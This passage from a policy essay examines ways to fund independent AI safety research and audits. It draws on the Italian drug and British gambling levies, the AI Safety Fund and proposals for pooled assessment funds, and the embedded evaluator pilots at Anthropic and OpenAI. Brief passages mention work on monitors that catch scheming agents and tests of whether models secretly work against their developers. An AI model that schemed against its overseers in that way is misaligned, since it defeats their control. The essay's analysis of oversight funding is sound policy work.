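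AIFA invited researchers to compete for grants. In one round, an international commission of experts ranked the proposals, and AIFA funded 51 of them for over €30 million, according to Fedaiisf, a federation of Italian drug sales representatives. In the three rounds from 2005 to 2007, AIFA approved 151 studies worth about €78 million, an average of roughly €520,000 each.

### What the Italian trials produced

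The best evidence on results comes from *Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016), which followed the rare-disease projects from those three rounds. AIFA approved 64 projects, for €13.7 million, and contracts were signed for 62 of them. By November 2015, researchers had published results from 39 of those 62 (63%). The median time from contract to publication was 74 months.

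That is slow, but not unusual for medicine. Traversa and colleagues cite a study of 894 trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada in which 59% had a full publication after a median of 11.6 years. AIFA's contracts also committed researchers to publishing in peer-reviewed journals, which may have helped. Researchers testing new treatments have to find patients with rare diseases and then wait for outcomes. Most AI safety experiments require neither step, so an AI levy should produce results sooner.

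Of the 39 published studies, four had findings that might transform treatment, and 12 more gave a clear answer, six in favour of the treatment and six against. The other 23 reported encouraging early results that needed larger trials. Traversa and colleagues sorted the studies by the researchers' own conclusions, so these counts may be too favourable. The 39 studies also account for less than a fifth of the money that AIFA awarded in those three rounds.

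A company might not have paid to discover some of the findings. One trial compared two versions of factor VIII, a clotting protein that people with severe haemophilia A lack. Some patients develop antibodies that stop the injected protein from working. Among 251 patients, the risk of this was 87% higher with the version made from engineered cells than with the far cheaper version made from donated blood. Another study tested a low dose of the drug rituximab in patients with a rare complication of hepatitis C. Based on the results, AIFA decided that the health service could provide that dose to everyone with the condition.

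Italy's programme did not change who runs most trials. In 2023, AIFA approved 611 clinical trials, and companies sponsored 82.7% of them. De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), who all work at AIFA or trained with it, report in *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* that non-commercial research on rare diseases has been shrinking. The levy paid for some useful trials that companies did not run, and an AI levy might well fund useful independent safety research while developers go on doing most safety research themselves.

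### Money without calls

Companies have owed the Italian charge every year since the law took effect, but AIFA has not invited proposals every year. After annual rounds from 2005 to 2007, it held calls in 2008, 2010 and 2012, then suspended the programme. The 2012 call was not complete until March 2016. Traversa and colleagues, writing that year, attributed the suspension partly to scepticism about the role and quality of independent research. AIFA later resumed the programme, and by 2018 it had run nine calls in total and supported 282 studies. The next call that De Paola and colleagues mention, in 2025, was worth €17.8 million. That was about a third less than the yearly average of €26 million in the first three rounds, before adjusting for inflation.

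A law that compels companies to pay doesn't by itself compel a public body to spend the money. A researcher could not plan a career around calls that came every year, then every two years, then not at all. In principle, the law could fix this fairly simply by requiring a call each year and a decision within a set time. In Britain, UKRI's five-year programme comes closer to this, but it is set out in a plan, not in the regulations. The post of programme head, which includes deciding how to allocate the money, lasts two years, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK Research and Innovation starts search for head of Gambling Research Programme*.

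Britain's levy has a further conflict of interest because DCMS, which directs it, is also the gambling industry's sponsoring ministry. LabourList accused DCMS of caring more about the health of companies than of customers, and said it had opposed increases in gambling taxes. UKRI chooses individual projects through peer review, but ministers control how the money is split and the overall direction. An AI levy would have the same conflict if the ministry in charge was also responsible for helping its country's AI companies grow.

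### Research funded by sales

Under both levies, research funding still depends on the industry's sales. Britain's gambling yield rose 4.4% to £17.46 billion in the year to March 2026 (Dawson, 2026, *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*). Online casinos accounted for all of the growth, with their yield up 14.8% to £5.7 billion (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). At the 1.1% levy rate, online casinos would owe about £63 million, more than half of what the whole levy raised in its first year. Their growth alone adds about £8 million to the levy, of which research would get £1.6 million.

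Research that leads the government to restrict gambling could reduce its own funding. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (September 2026) recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising and accepted that it would shrink the industry. If a ban cut the levy's base by a fifth, research funding would drop from £24 million to about £19 million a year, just when the government needed studies of whether the ban had worked and whether gamblers had moved to illegal sites. Treatment could shrink as harm fell, but the need for research might remain.

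UKRI's researchers don't lose their own grants when they publish findings unwelcome to bookmakers, so the incentive to avoid such findings is much weaker than it was with GambleAware and falls on the field as a whole. A levy on AI developers' revenue would raise the most when sales were highest and the least after an accident or a legal pause, when outside researchers would have the most to investigate. A legislature could reduce these swings by charging on average revenue over several years, or by letting the allocating body save part of its income in good years, as the FDIC does with bank premiums.

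## The AI Safety Fund and the proposal for an AI Assessment Fund

AI developers have so far paid for outside safety research mostly by choice. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropic donors in starting the AI Safety Fund, a voluntary pool of more than $10 million. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, a few months earlier. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the other donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

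The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes the fund's first grants, which went to researchers it had approached itself rather than to winners of an open competition. The researchers were to develop better ways of measuring what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already released. In November 2024 it published an update on its grants and the next chance to apply.

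Late that year the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of AI agents, and synthetic content such as AI-generated images, and it received more than 100. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, 11 applicants received just over $5 million in total. The average of about $460,000 is close to the average grant in Italy's early drug-trial rounds. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, received a grant to build monitors that catch scheming agents. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm.

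The fund is small beside its contributors' budgets. Anthropic alone spent about $61 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so $10 million would have covered roughly four hours of that spending. Philanthropists gave part of the money, so the companies' share is smaller still. Britain's levy on bookmakers is due to give researchers on gambling harm more than twice as much every year as the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

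### After the independent administrator closed

The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so an organisation founded by four of the fund's contributors now allocates the money. No public sponsor has a say over the fund's directors, unlike at the Health Effects Institute, where the Environmental Protection Agency has one. No government runs the fund either, whereas a British government institute runs the Alignment Project.

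The Forum took over the fund from Meridian during the second round, after the fund asked for proposals but before it announced the winners. The Forum called the review rigorous but did not name the reviewers.

The list of winners gives little sign of capture, though. A monitor that catches scheming agents could embarrass any of the four companies, and so could SecureBio's tests. The fund's independence is more likely to be limited by what its researchers can't study. If the fund has kept its rule about released models, they can't use its money to examine how the companies train their systems or what those systems do inside the companies before release.

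The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. The second round used about half of the fund, and the first round and running costs came out of the other half, so the remainder is probably a few million dollars at most. Narrow projects make sense with so little money, but they also give the Forum more control, because it sets the questions that researchers would propose in an open call. Companies may well know the bottlenecks better than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from some of the answers. They have no obligation to refill the fund when it runs out.

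### A fund that would pay for inspections

In July 2025, the month after Meridian's announcement, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a larger fund than the AI Safety Fund. Santeri Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie at SaferAI, both nonprofits concerned with AI risk. Their AI Assessment Fund would pay outside experts to inspect the leading developers by testing their models and checking their safety claims, whereas the AI Safety Fund gives researchers grants to develop methods.

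The proposal's historical model is Germany's TÜV organisations. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery, killing one person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. Industry has therefore paid for serious inspection before without a law requiring it. But a boiler owner could lose his own brewery in an explosion, while much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. That makes AI companies less likely to pay for enough inspection voluntarily.

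Each company would contribute

contribution = 0.05% × its capital spending on general-purpose AI

Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of the top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, which gives contributions of $9.5 million to $50 million per company. They round this to $10–50 million and note that it is in the same range as the average fee that S&P 500 companies pay their auditors. Using the unrounded figures, four companies would contribute $38 million to $200 million in total. If the $19–100 billion includes warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, the contributions would be smaller.

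Each company's contribution would rise by $5 million for every extra $10 billion of capital spending, so a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

A charge on capital spending might collect almost nothing from developers that rent their chips. The cloud provider buys the hardware and records the capital spending, while the developer records the rent as an ordinary expense. A charge on compute expense would avoid this. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense comes to about $22 billion a year. A 0.05% charge on that would be $11 million a year, about as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its donors in three years. The assessment fund would have to count each chip only once, or the cloud provider and the developer would both pay for it.

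### The argument from Enron

The main argument for a pool is the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen saw signs of fraud and ignored them because it did not want to upset a valuable client. The collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

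Many AI assessors are small, and one that gets most of its income from a single developer would have a similar reason to soften a report. Koivula and Tlaie list other pressures. An assessor may hope to work for the developer later, or may hold shares in it, which is fairly likely when staff have come from AI companies and can't yet sell their stock. They add that research on financial auditing has found such incentives bias auditors' findings towards what managers want.

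Under the proposal, the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a developer could not replace an assessor whose report it disliked, and assessors would gain nothing by pleasing the companies they inspected. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve testing methods. This arrangement should also reduce the risk of breaking competition law, a concern whenever rivals pool their money.

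A voluntary pool would still leave the biggest payers with some power. Suppose four companies have capital spending of $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion and $100 billion. They would contribute $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $50 million, so the largest would supply 45% of the budget. It couldn't fire an assessor, but it could leave the pool, and the nonprofit's managers would know that. This is still better than an assessor relying on one client for all its income, but a compulsory levy would remove the threat of leaving.

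The pool also wouldn't stop an assessor from selling other services to the companies it inspects, as Arthur Andersen did when it sold consulting to Enron while auditing its books. After Enron collapsed, American law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, but companies continued to pay for their own audits. An AI Assessment Fund would go further by changing who pays assessors, and it would need a similar ban on selling other services.

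Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation keeps assessors from growing too close to a developer, but each new assessor has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Few groups are qualified to assess AI, and one of them, METR, has agreed to work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rotation might therefore only move the same few groups from one developer to another.

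The plan depends on the Frontier Model Forum to start it, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's management of that fund as a precedent for independent administration, but Meridian had already said it was closing. They also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund would probably struggle to enforce those penalties, because companies could stop paying into it.

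### Assessors inside the companies

Since then the companies have chosen assessors themselves and let them work inside. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

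The six people METR sent to Anthropic use its equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

The company used that power heavily in the first big report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see where evidence was missing but had to trust METR about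 what it contained.

Daniel Krewski's team could publish its full reanalysis of the Harvard air pollution study because only the participants' identities were secret. At an AI company, the finding itself is often secret. For example, rivals may learn which training method to copy from a report of how much AI sped it up.

A company that chooses its own assessor doesn't always get a lenient one. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a part of an Anthropic risk report which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said the report did not adequately support it. The report's evidence included a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports of the model automating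 any key field. Anthropic kept METR as an assessor after this criticism and gave it deeper access five months later. This is only one case, and a developer with a reputation for caution may gain from having a strict assessor.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. The programme that followed in November, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Each of the four assessors has its own task, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the details of several agreements.

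| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Findings, after redaction |
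| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Examine the inside of models during training to find and fix problems | Some findings as the work goes on |

Goodfire is the hardest to call independent, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal suggests money would not easily sway its assessments, but Koivula and Tlaie's fund would probably not have picked a firm that the developer it assesses had wanted to own.

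Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Under its terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI can still refuse to confirm something when silence benefits it, but Apollo can report the refusal.

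Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain these conditions publicly as essential to the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had used that right by early December to say that the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Before the pilot began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

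Other researchers made similar complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to deter the employees with the most to disclose. Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI employee who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships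 over time.

### Money is not the only hold

OpenAI's general policy is to offer all its outside assessors direct payment or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). That rule addresses the crudest form of pressure but not Andersen's problem, which was the fear of losing future work.

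Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is one of the assessors that take no money. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI covers only the compute, devices and a place to work. Financially, Transluce is about as independent as Koivula and Tlaie could want. Yet OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. The six-week pilot covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The public will therefore learn only about released models, which are all that a researcher with an AI Safety Fund grant could have studied.

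Transluce has some protection. It will report which access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and it can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. But it hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027 and hasn't settled the terms, so it has a reason to keep OpenAI's goodwill even though no fee is at stake. A pooled fund would not remove that reason, because the assessor would still need the developer to grant access.

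The terms are better than they were a year earlier. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, and classed the assessors' own results from unreleased models as confidential. Now Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is ordinary good practice for a security hole, but a delayed warning about a model still in training could reach the public after the decision it might have influenced.

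GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper that Tlaie co-wrote, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disputes. Pilots of six weeks and four months fall well short of that. Continuous assessment would cost more, and a pooled fund is a natural way to pay for it. If a team of six cost $3 million a year, a hypothetical figure that excludes compute, Anthropic's $11 million contribution would cover three such teams for a year.

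### Who pays when audits become compulsory

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unless the state arranges something else, each developer will presumably hire and pay its own auditor, as listed companies do. Developers could then still shop around for a lenient auditor.

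The state could require developers to pay into a fund like Koivula and Tlaie's, which would assign the auditors, so no company could threaten to leave. The standards authority that leading labs are planning might offer to assign auditors instead, but it would be founded by the companies under audit. Whoever assigns them, the auditors will need a legal right to see unreleased models and publish their findings. Otherwise, they will have to negotiate for both with the companies they audit.

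## The Alignment Project and how much money outside researchers can use

In Britain, a public body already distributes money from AI companies, though for research instead of audits. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on alignment, or how to make AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. The institute runs the funding competition, and the companies contribute voluntarily, as they did to the AI Safety Fund.

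The fund opened with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it, as do public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia and several philanthropic funders.

Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million. If the 60 winning projects shared the whole £27 million, they averaged £450,000. Some got much less. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, announced $165,000 each for four Canadian projects, for one year with a possible second. Winners can also get compute, which university researchers often lack. The launch offer included up to £5 million in cloud credits, DIGIT reported, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named Amazon and Anthropic as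 the suppliers.

### How the institute chose 60 projects

The first application allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and whether the team could deliver. More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the institute shortlisted 101.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's guidance document, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, kept these sponsors off the panel that judged the proposals. The Health Effects Institute similarly uses separate committees to select studies and to review them. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full Alignment Project proposals.

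The guidance also let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle favour research that suited it. OpenAI joined only in 2026, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its money did not affect the selection and paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. Anthropic and Amazon joined at the launch, so the timing of their funding doesn't rule out influence on the selection. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, a member of OpenAI's board, Yoshua Bengio and several academics.

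Three of the winners show the range of projects. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. None of these projects obviously needs an unreleased model from one of the big labs.

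Winners must send the institute a final report, but the guidance contains no promise to publish it, whereas the Health Effects Institute publishes a report on every study. Winners also normally receive their money monthly in arrears. This favours established groups such as universities, because a new nonprofit with no reserves may struggle to wait for payment. Some of the awards from Britain's gambling levy seem to have favoured established groups too.

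### What a 7.5% success rate shows

The Alignment Project funded 60 of about 800 applications, or 7.5%. The number of applications shows that many people want money for alignment research, but not how many of them would have used it well.

Applying took little effort, and the institute encouraged applications from people who were new to the field or unsure whether their idea qualified. The first decisions were due one week after the deadline. Reading 800 applications for 20 minutes each takes about 267 hours, a full week's work for seven people. Such a quick reading can remove off-topic proposals, but it could easily miss a good idea from an unknown team.

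The later stage is more informative because about 59% of the shortlisted proposals won money. At the average grant, funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million more. If reviewers had thought the whole shortlist worth funding, the round could have used about £45 million, or $60 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift. That is probably the best available estimate of how much the field could have used through this competition, and it is about 12% of the $500 million that the hypothetical 5% levy raised from a single developer.

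Money limited the round to some extent. At the average grant, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, and the extra £12 million roughly covered the other 27. But it isn't clear whether the best of the 41 losing finalists were nearly as good as the winners. An allocating body could easily answer this by publishing how many proposals its reviewers rated as worth funding, including any it couldn't afford.

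Reviewing may also become harder as applications multiply. In 2026 a British cybersecurity research call funded by UK Research and Innovation used AI to reject half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days after that article, the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that researchers had objected and the organisers had agreed to look again at every application.

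### The second round that did not open

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners in February 2026, it planned to take new applications that summer. The UK government made the same promise in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute has since changed the notice on *The Alignment Project* to say that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026. It gives no reason, but expects to run other academic grant programmes.

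The most likely explanation is that the people who ran the fund left. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had grown from 4 to 16 staff in six months, and the institute described plans in a job advertisement to raise more than £100 million for alignment research. In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there. He launched it in June with two colleagues from the alignment team, and more of the team's researchers followed. By October, the institute's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* included a job leading part of its alignment work and an invitation to possible research directors.

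The other plausible reason is a shortage of money. The first round gave out everything the fund had, so a second round would have needed new pledges, and raising them was partly the alignment team's job. The two explanations may therefore be largely the same.

In July, Irving's nonprofit, Resolution, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. The grant (about £119 million) is more than four times what the Alignment Project gave to 60 projects. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, six weeks passed between the first conversation and the final confirmation. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing winners. A funder can move that fast when it already knows the applicants, but an economist at Yale with a new idea probably wouldn't have had that first conversation.

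Coefficient also tied part of the grant to how much Resolution could use, promising $108 million outright and the other $52 million only if Resolution hires well enough and needs the compute. A body that allocated a levy could do the same, so that a group that failed to find good people would not have to spend the money on worse ones.

### What $1 billion a year would employ

The number of researchers a levy could employ is its yearly revenue divided by the full yearly cost of each researcher, including compute and support staff. Resolution's grant gives a rough idea of that cost. The group wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. If the $108 million grant lasted three years and paid for an average of 60 people, each would cost $600,000 a year. The other two costs in the table are hypothetical.

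| Yearly cost per researcher | What it might pay for | Researchers on $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | A university post with little compute | 5,000 |
| $600,000 | A post at a group like Resolution | About 1,670 |
| $2 million | A researcher who directs many AI agents | 500 |

At $600,000 per person, the $1 billion levy would fund about 21 organisations of 80 people. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, has recruited a little over 100 technical staff. The Alignment Project's average grant is also about $600,000. If the allocating body made grants of that size, it could fund all 800 applications and still have more than half of the money left.

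These comparisons don't give the total number of safety researchers, which depends on who counts as one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists under OpenAI both tests for scheming and a paper on how training data affects models of different sizes. A broad definition could include thousands of ordinary machine learning researchers. Many of them could learn to do safety work, so a levy's effect would depend heavily on how quickly the field can train people.

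### The shortage of people who can lead

Resolution's founders say one bottleneck to spending the money now available is a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new groups. They admit they may be making the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. They also don't plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring, so one of the biggest grants in the field will train few newcomers.

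A simple model shows what this does to a levy. Suppose outside groups start with 100 people who can lead a team, and each leads four junior researchers. That makes 500 people, who cost $300 million a year at $600,000 each. Suppose also that 15% of the junior researchers become able to lead each year. The number of leaders then grows each year by a factor of

1 + (4 × 0.15) = 1.6

| Year | Leaders | All researchers | Cost | Left over from $1 billion |
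|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | $300m | $700m |
| 2 | 160 | 800 | $480m | $520m |
| 3 | 256 | 1,280 | $768m | $232m |
| 4 | 410 | 2,048 | $1,229m | None |

In the first three years, the field could use only about half of the $3 billion the levy raised. The 100 and the 15% are guesses, but with any plausible figures some of the money would go unused at the start. A legislature could begin with a low rate and raise it on a fixed schedule, or let the allocating body save the surplus. A body required to spend everything each year would have to fund weak work.

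AI companies also hire many of the people the field trains. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a commercial guide to grants, reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's safety fellows later joined the company full-time. If companies hired 40% of the new leaders in the model, the growth factor would fall to 1.36, and the field could not use the full $1 billion until the fifth year. Those researchers would still do safety work, but as company employees.

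Pay is one reason they leave. The institute advertised a *Sub Team Lead* job at £105,000 to £145,000 on its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually pay, but it can't match the shares that employees of the leading labs receive. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

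A levy could pay for higher salaries, but some of that money would buy no extra research. If outside groups raised pay by $200,000 a year for 500 people they already employed, they would spend an extra $100 million a year for the same work. The raises would be worth it only if they kept enough of those people from leaving or attracted people from other fields.

### Compute and access

Compute is easier to buy than experience, and companies sometimes give it away. The AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits don't help researchers who need to study an unreleased model.

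Resolution's founders expect access to the strongest models to depend partly on security. A lab may refuse to share a model with a small group that can't protect it, or may need someone else's permission to share it. Security has large fixed costs, so the founders argue for one big organisation that can spread them over many projects. At $600,000 per researcher, a hypothetical fixed security cost of $2 million a year would take two-thirds of the budget of a five-person group, but only about 4% of the budget of an 80-person one.

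Not all research needs that access. When Irving moved from Google DeepMind to the institute, he believed that most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". He accepts that some experiments, such as training runs at full scale, are easiest inside a lab, but he thinks labs come to treat those experiments as the important ones and that their safety teams use a fairly narrow range of methods. OpenAI likewise wrote, when it announced its grant, that labs have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research. Their agreement is notable, even though Irving had a new outside group to promote and OpenAI had an interest in looking open.

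Outside researchers could therefore use more money for theory and work on open models than for testing systems that only a few companies have. A levy law that didn't give them access to those systems would push grants towards theory and open models, whatever the allocating body preferred.

### Research by AI agents

Resolution plans to spend heavily on compute because it expects AI agents to do much of the work. Its founders argue that since late 2025 agents have been good enough at coding to run experiments, and that models can now do mathematical research. If they are right, the same amount of levy-funded research would need fewer people.

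They give the example of the unit distance conjecture, a claim about distances between points by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI had disproved shortly before they wrote in June 2026. Mathematicians could check the answer because the problem was clearly stated. Many of the harder questions in AI safety, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested, have no such check.

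Choosing what to work on takes a different skill. According to Resolution's founders, long experience and close mentoring teach people which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and in June 2026 models had less of this judgment than the best human researchers. The founders also expect some mistakes in work that relies on this judgment to be very hard to catch.

Suppose one researcher's agents produce 20 results a month and an expert needs a day to check each one, which fills the expert's working month. Doubling the spending on agents would produce 40 results, and 20 would go unchecked. The field could spend the extra money, but the money would add little reliable knowledge until checking became faster or more people could do it.

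Resolution favours theory because a proof is easier to check than a judgment about which experiment matters. Its founders concede that their proofs will be about simplified models of AI, so experiments will still be needed to test whether the results hold for real systems. They are also not confident that automation will work in time.

Models' weaker judgment also makes it risky to let AI choose the grants. Removing clearly off-topic applications is probably easier than choosing between two serious proposals, but a fund with thousands of applications would be tempted to use AI for both. Agents also make applications easier to write, so expert reviewers could become scarce sooner than researchers.

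### Donors who own AI shares

Coefficient Giving already pays for much of the research that a levy would fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 and was on track for about $2 billion in 2026 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Most of its causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, are unrelated to AI.

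In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI later brought in to analyse the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. That grant was worth about as much as the whole Alignment Project. The Resolution grant was larger, and Berger called it Coefficient's biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder, so it has more influence over Resolution than any company has over the Alignment Project. Other groups have a wider range of funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund among its backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

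Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% a year, that would be about $37 billion. Payout rates will probably be closer to the 5% minimum, according to *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, a guide by the consultancy Geneva Global. At 5%, donors would give about $18.5 billion a year. If 2% of the money went to AI safety, the field would get $370 million to $740 million a year.

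Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Suppose a donor holds $800 million of shares in one developer and plans to give them away over eight years. An outside group that depends on those gifts finds that the developer's newest model is unsafe. If the group publishes and the share price halves, the donor has $400 million left to give, and the group may have halved its own future income. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the labs partly so that they could speak loudly if alignment turned out to be very hard, but they hope to raise more money from a mixture of sources, some of which would lose money if people believed that warning.

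Such donors wouldn't necessarily try to suppress a finding. Many of them presumably became interested in safety because they take the danger seriously, and a donor can remove most of the conflict by selling the shares before making grants. But companies often bar employees from selling for some months after a listing, and a donor who expects the price to rise has a reason to wait. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) recalls an earlier case of dependence on one source of wealth, that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was a leading donor to the same causes before his fortune collapsed.

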